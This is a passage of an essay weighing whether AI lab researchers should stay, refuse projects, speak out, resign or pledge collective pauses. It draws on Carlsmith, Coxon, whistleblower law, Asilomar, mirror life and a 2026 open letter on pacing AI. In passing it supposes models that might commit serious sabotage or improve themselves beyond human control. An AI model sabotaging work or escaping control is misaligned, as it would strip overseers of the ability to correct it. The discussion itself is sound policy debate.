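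Carlsmith still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A frontier lab can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, set an example for the industry and give governments credible evidence of danger. He feels worse about the race when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that the comparison must include what its staff would do instead. He also thinks a person can be right to work at an organisation that does more harm than good, if their own work there helps enough. He mentions Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seems right to him.

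Carlsmith himself points out the main weakness in this defence. He is wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business, yet dropping out of the race might be the most valuable thing it could do. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith also accepts that owning shares in Anthropic could bias him. A commenter on his essay argued that someone who judges whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly influenced them, and another reader answered that people often fail to notice what influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for his and his family's security. He tries to live so that he could comfortably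 afford to leave. That helps, but he would still lose money by leaving. A binding promise to give the shares away would reduce the conflict further.

So a researcher can believe the number and still be right to stay, but staying is much easier to justify for some researchers than for others. Hubinger's job is to make AI safer, whereas Coxon's was to make it more capable. To justify staying, Coxon would have had to argue that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead. Because their jobs were different, both men may have made the right choice.

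The defence is also much weaker for someone who stays and keeps quiet. Carlsmith believes that companies should not have the power to endanger everyone alive, and he published that view before he started work. An employee who shares this view but lets the public believe the danger is negligible helps the company impose a risk that people do not know about. Staying therefore creates a stronger duty to be honest about the danger, though not a duty to publish every secret.

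Anyone who stays should also know what would make them leave. Carlsmith says he would see being kept from writing freely as a strong reason to go. A reader of his essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, who spoke for himself and not for Anthropic, on when he would halt development if he ran an AI company. He would stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he was unsure what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade others. That is reasonable, but most warnings will probably be uncertain, and an employee can always find a reason to wait for a clearer one. It would be safer to choose a definite condition in advance, such as the lab releasing a model after its own evaluators say they cannot rule out serious sabotage.

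### Refusing particular projects

A researcher can also stay and refuse some of the work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote that he would not be willing to help OpenAI resume capabilities development without far stronger assurances than it had given in public. An employee who took this position would be offering to do the work if stated conditions were met, which gives managers a reason to improve the safeguards. The employee would also give up less than by resigning, but might lose a promotion or eventually the job.

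The more good a project could do, the more likely a researcher must think the danger is before refusing to work on it. The threshold was about one in ten million for the slightly better chatbot and about 1% for the system that could save 80 million lives. A researcher should therefore be much quicker to refuse work on a risky product that few people need than on a risky medicine.

If one person refuses to do the work, a colleague may do it instead, but a large group can change a company's policy. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir.

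People outside the labs face a milder form of the question. The designer Andy Matuschak long regarded AI risk as somebody else's problem, until he began having ideas for products based on large language models. In an unfinished note, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (Matuschak, 2023), he wondered whether designing such products, or even discussing them publicly, would make the danger worse. He feared that refusing entirely might more or less end his career, because these models would soon be everywhere. A designer adds to the danger mainly by bringing the labs customers and attention, and one designer brings very little of either. Giving up a career to avoid that seems excessive. Declining to build a product that gives an unsupervised agent access to people's bank accounts would be a much smaller sacrifice and would prevent a more direct harm.

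### Speaking out

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked the labs to protect people who go public after other channels have failed.

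Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names. One who signed openly, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take back former employees' shares and released most of them from the promise.

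California lawmakers met part of the letter's demands in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to show that anyone broke the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns.

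The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher would probably not qualify, even though they may be the first to see what a new model can do. It also does not protect someone who goes to the press or posts on X. The European Union's general whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, can protect a person who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But they apply to breaches of the law, so someone who thinks a legal race is too dangerous still has little protection.

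Coxon's warning was of that kind, and critics complained that it contained nothing to act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, examples of warnings that managers had ignored, or a proposal for new laws. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had not revealed any non-public information or specific wrongdoing by either company.

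Krietzberg's description is accurate, but it counts against Coxon only if there was wrongdoing to reveal, and Coxon said he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic. The criticism that he proposed nothing goes too far, because paddo quotes a later post in which he wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon did not explain who would impose the ban, when it would end or how anyone would check that companies obeyed it, so Forlini was right to ask for more. She also saw some value in the warning, because a resignation without documents might make it easier for colleagues to speak, and two of them did so within a day.

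Researchers can speak out without thinking catastrophe is likely, since someone who puts the risk at 1% can say so. But they need to be accurate about what they have seen, what they only fear and how sure they are. The main danger of speaking out is misleading people. Readers who mistake a personal guess for a measurement may panic, or stop listening when nothing happens.

### What leaving adds

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason not to criticise the industry. Giving up his Anthropic shares made his warning more credible than a similar one from someone waiting to sell theirs.

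The money lost by resigning matters less to the moral calculation than one might expect. Suppose that resigning costs a researcher $2 million, enough to save 400 lives if donated to a charity that saves one for every $5,000. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would still do more good by resigning if it lowered that risk by more than one part in two million. If the researcher puts the risk at 0.1%, resigning would have to lower it by more than one part in 20,000. It is much harder to know whether leaving lowers the risk at all. Someone else may fill the post, and the researcher loses access to the models and any say in how the lab uses them.

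A capabilities researcher has a fairly simple case for leaving. If they think the project's risk is above its break-even probability, they should expect their work to do more harm than good, even if replaceability makes both effects small. A safety researcher has a case for leaving only if they also think that their work does little to reduce the danger, that it mostly helps the lab go faster, or that they could do more elsewhere.

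Leaving can also draw attention to a warning. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread because Hubinger and others who still worked at the labs confirmed it. If so, Coxon by leaving and Hubinger by staying each made the other's words more effective.

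It is less clear that the attention changed what the labs did. The day after publishing his plan to pace AI development, Dario Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His plan did not involve halting training, and paddo concludes that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a reasonable judgement in mid-September. Two months later, Anthropic did delay its next model, but nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation contributed to the delay.

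### Should lab work carry a stigma?

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway". Some opponents of the labs want to add social pressure to that appeal. Newport told his readers they should be angry and backed the AI critic Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Others go further and want people to shun lab employees until they quit. They argue that years of friendly discussion have not slowed the race, and that nobody will believe a warning about the end of humanity from people who go to parties with those they accuse of causing it.

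Widespread stigma against the work has one advantage over a single resignation, because it also discourages the people who might fill the vacancy. But it discourages the most conscientious people first. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 applicants care a great deal about safety. If stigma puts off half of them but only a tenth of the rest, the lab still has 780 applicants, and the share who care about safety has fallen from 30% to 19%. The stigma might still be worthwhile if the lab then struggled to hire enough good researchers. If the lab still had plenty, it would move almost as fast with less careful staff.

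Stigmatizing researchers also requires much more confidence that their work is dangerous than issuing a warning does, because stigma harms particular people who may turn out to be right. Informed people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than 100, and a researcher who has studied the evidence and puts the risk at 0.1% is not a villain for acting on that view. Critics can condemn the work without calling everyone who does it evil. They can tell a friend at a lab that the project is indefensible and keep talking to them, which makes it easier for the friend to change their mind. They can also judge people by their jobs and conduct. Someone who trains the most dangerous systems and mocks all concern deserves more criticism than someone who runs the safety tests and publishes the bad results.

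### Asilomar and mirror life

Every option so far faces the objection that others will carry on the work. Scientists in other fields have sometimes answered it by stopping together.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

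The following February, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, including using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They deferred a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not occur.

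Each scientist gave up little by pausing, because nobody lost a discovery to a rival who kept working. So even a small chance of disaster was enough to justify a few months' delay while they found out more. But they had advantages that AI researchers lack. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public funding, so funders could enforce the rules. Berg later doubted that the same approach would work in fields where companies employ many of the experts. Critics have objected that the scientists left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and decided largely among themselves which risks the public would bear.

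A more recent case is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Some biologists wanted to build one, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs. But immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

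In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror life, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her project to build a mirror cell. The group did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, so medicine could keep most of the benefits.

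Here the scientists put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make a mirror bacterium, and some of them applied that standard to their own work. They gave up little by doing so, because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, few laboratories were trying to make one, and no company depended on it. AI researchers are trying to agree on restraint when their employers already sell the technology and have invested heavily in the next version.

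### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The largest attempt so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. At its release, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

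The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to be able to pause or slow down if AI began to improve itself faster than people could understand or control it, but they did not ask anyone to do so immediately. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

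Signatories risked little, since many of their own bosses had signed too, and they needed to give catastrophe only a modest probability. Some are far more worried. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, though he calls his numbers very approximate. He would use the extra time to improve methods for seeing what happens inside models, to train independent auditors and to study individual incidents in depth.

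The letter's obvious weakness is that nobody who signed it promised to do anything. The lab employees kept working while they asked for rules, whereas Berg and his colleagues had stopped before working out theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* nevertheless defends the letter on the grounds that it made slowing down a respectable proposal, gave policy experts an endorsement to cite, and let everyone at the labs know that their executives accepted the idea. This last effect matters for joint action because people are more willing to hold back if they know that others would too. The same article gives a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter. If they were, it would be weaker evidence of what the staff think, but stronger evidence that the companies would accept rules that bound them all.

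Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause development at once, and reminded them that their companies had promised to stop if AI became too dangerous to control. By Barnett's count of the lives lost to delay, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of extinction above about 8%. Hubinger's estimate is above that threshold, but the survey median is only 5%. Barnett's count assumes that AI would prevent all deaths in its first year. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, the threshold falls to about 0.8%, and most of the researchers surveyed would be above it.

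### Stopping without waiting for everyone

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks that individual labs should not wait for an agreement. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab's owners and staff would also die in an extinction, so continuing is not always in their interest. If their work adds one percentage point to the risk, they are accepting a 1% chance of death for whatever they gain by staying in the race. When the danger is great enough, stopping is better for them even if nobody follows, and it also makes stopping easier for others. Mowshowitz did not think the danger had reached that point, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

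Carlsmith points out that this reasoning has a limit, because some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, and no example of restraint will persuade them. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break laws against collusion. Samuel Hammond, in another post that Mowshowitz quotes, therefore proposes a narrow exemption that would let American companies coordinate delays, share safety practices and fund independent evaluators. He leaves the problem of China for later.

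Employees acting together have more power than the argument from replaceability suggests. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. They were trying to restore him, not to slow AI development, but they showed that a lab can't easily replace nearly all of its staff at once.

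Researchers who want to slow down could use the same power through a conditional pledge. Each would promise to stop capabilities work on a certain date if, say, half the technical staff at every leading American lab had promised the same. A researcher who signed would not have to stop alone, and the labs could not replace thousands of specialists in a few weeks. Many people who are only moderately worried would need to sign, so the pledge might never reach its threshold. In that case nobody would have to stop, but if the organisers published the count, the labs and the public would know how many researchers were willing to stop if enough others did.
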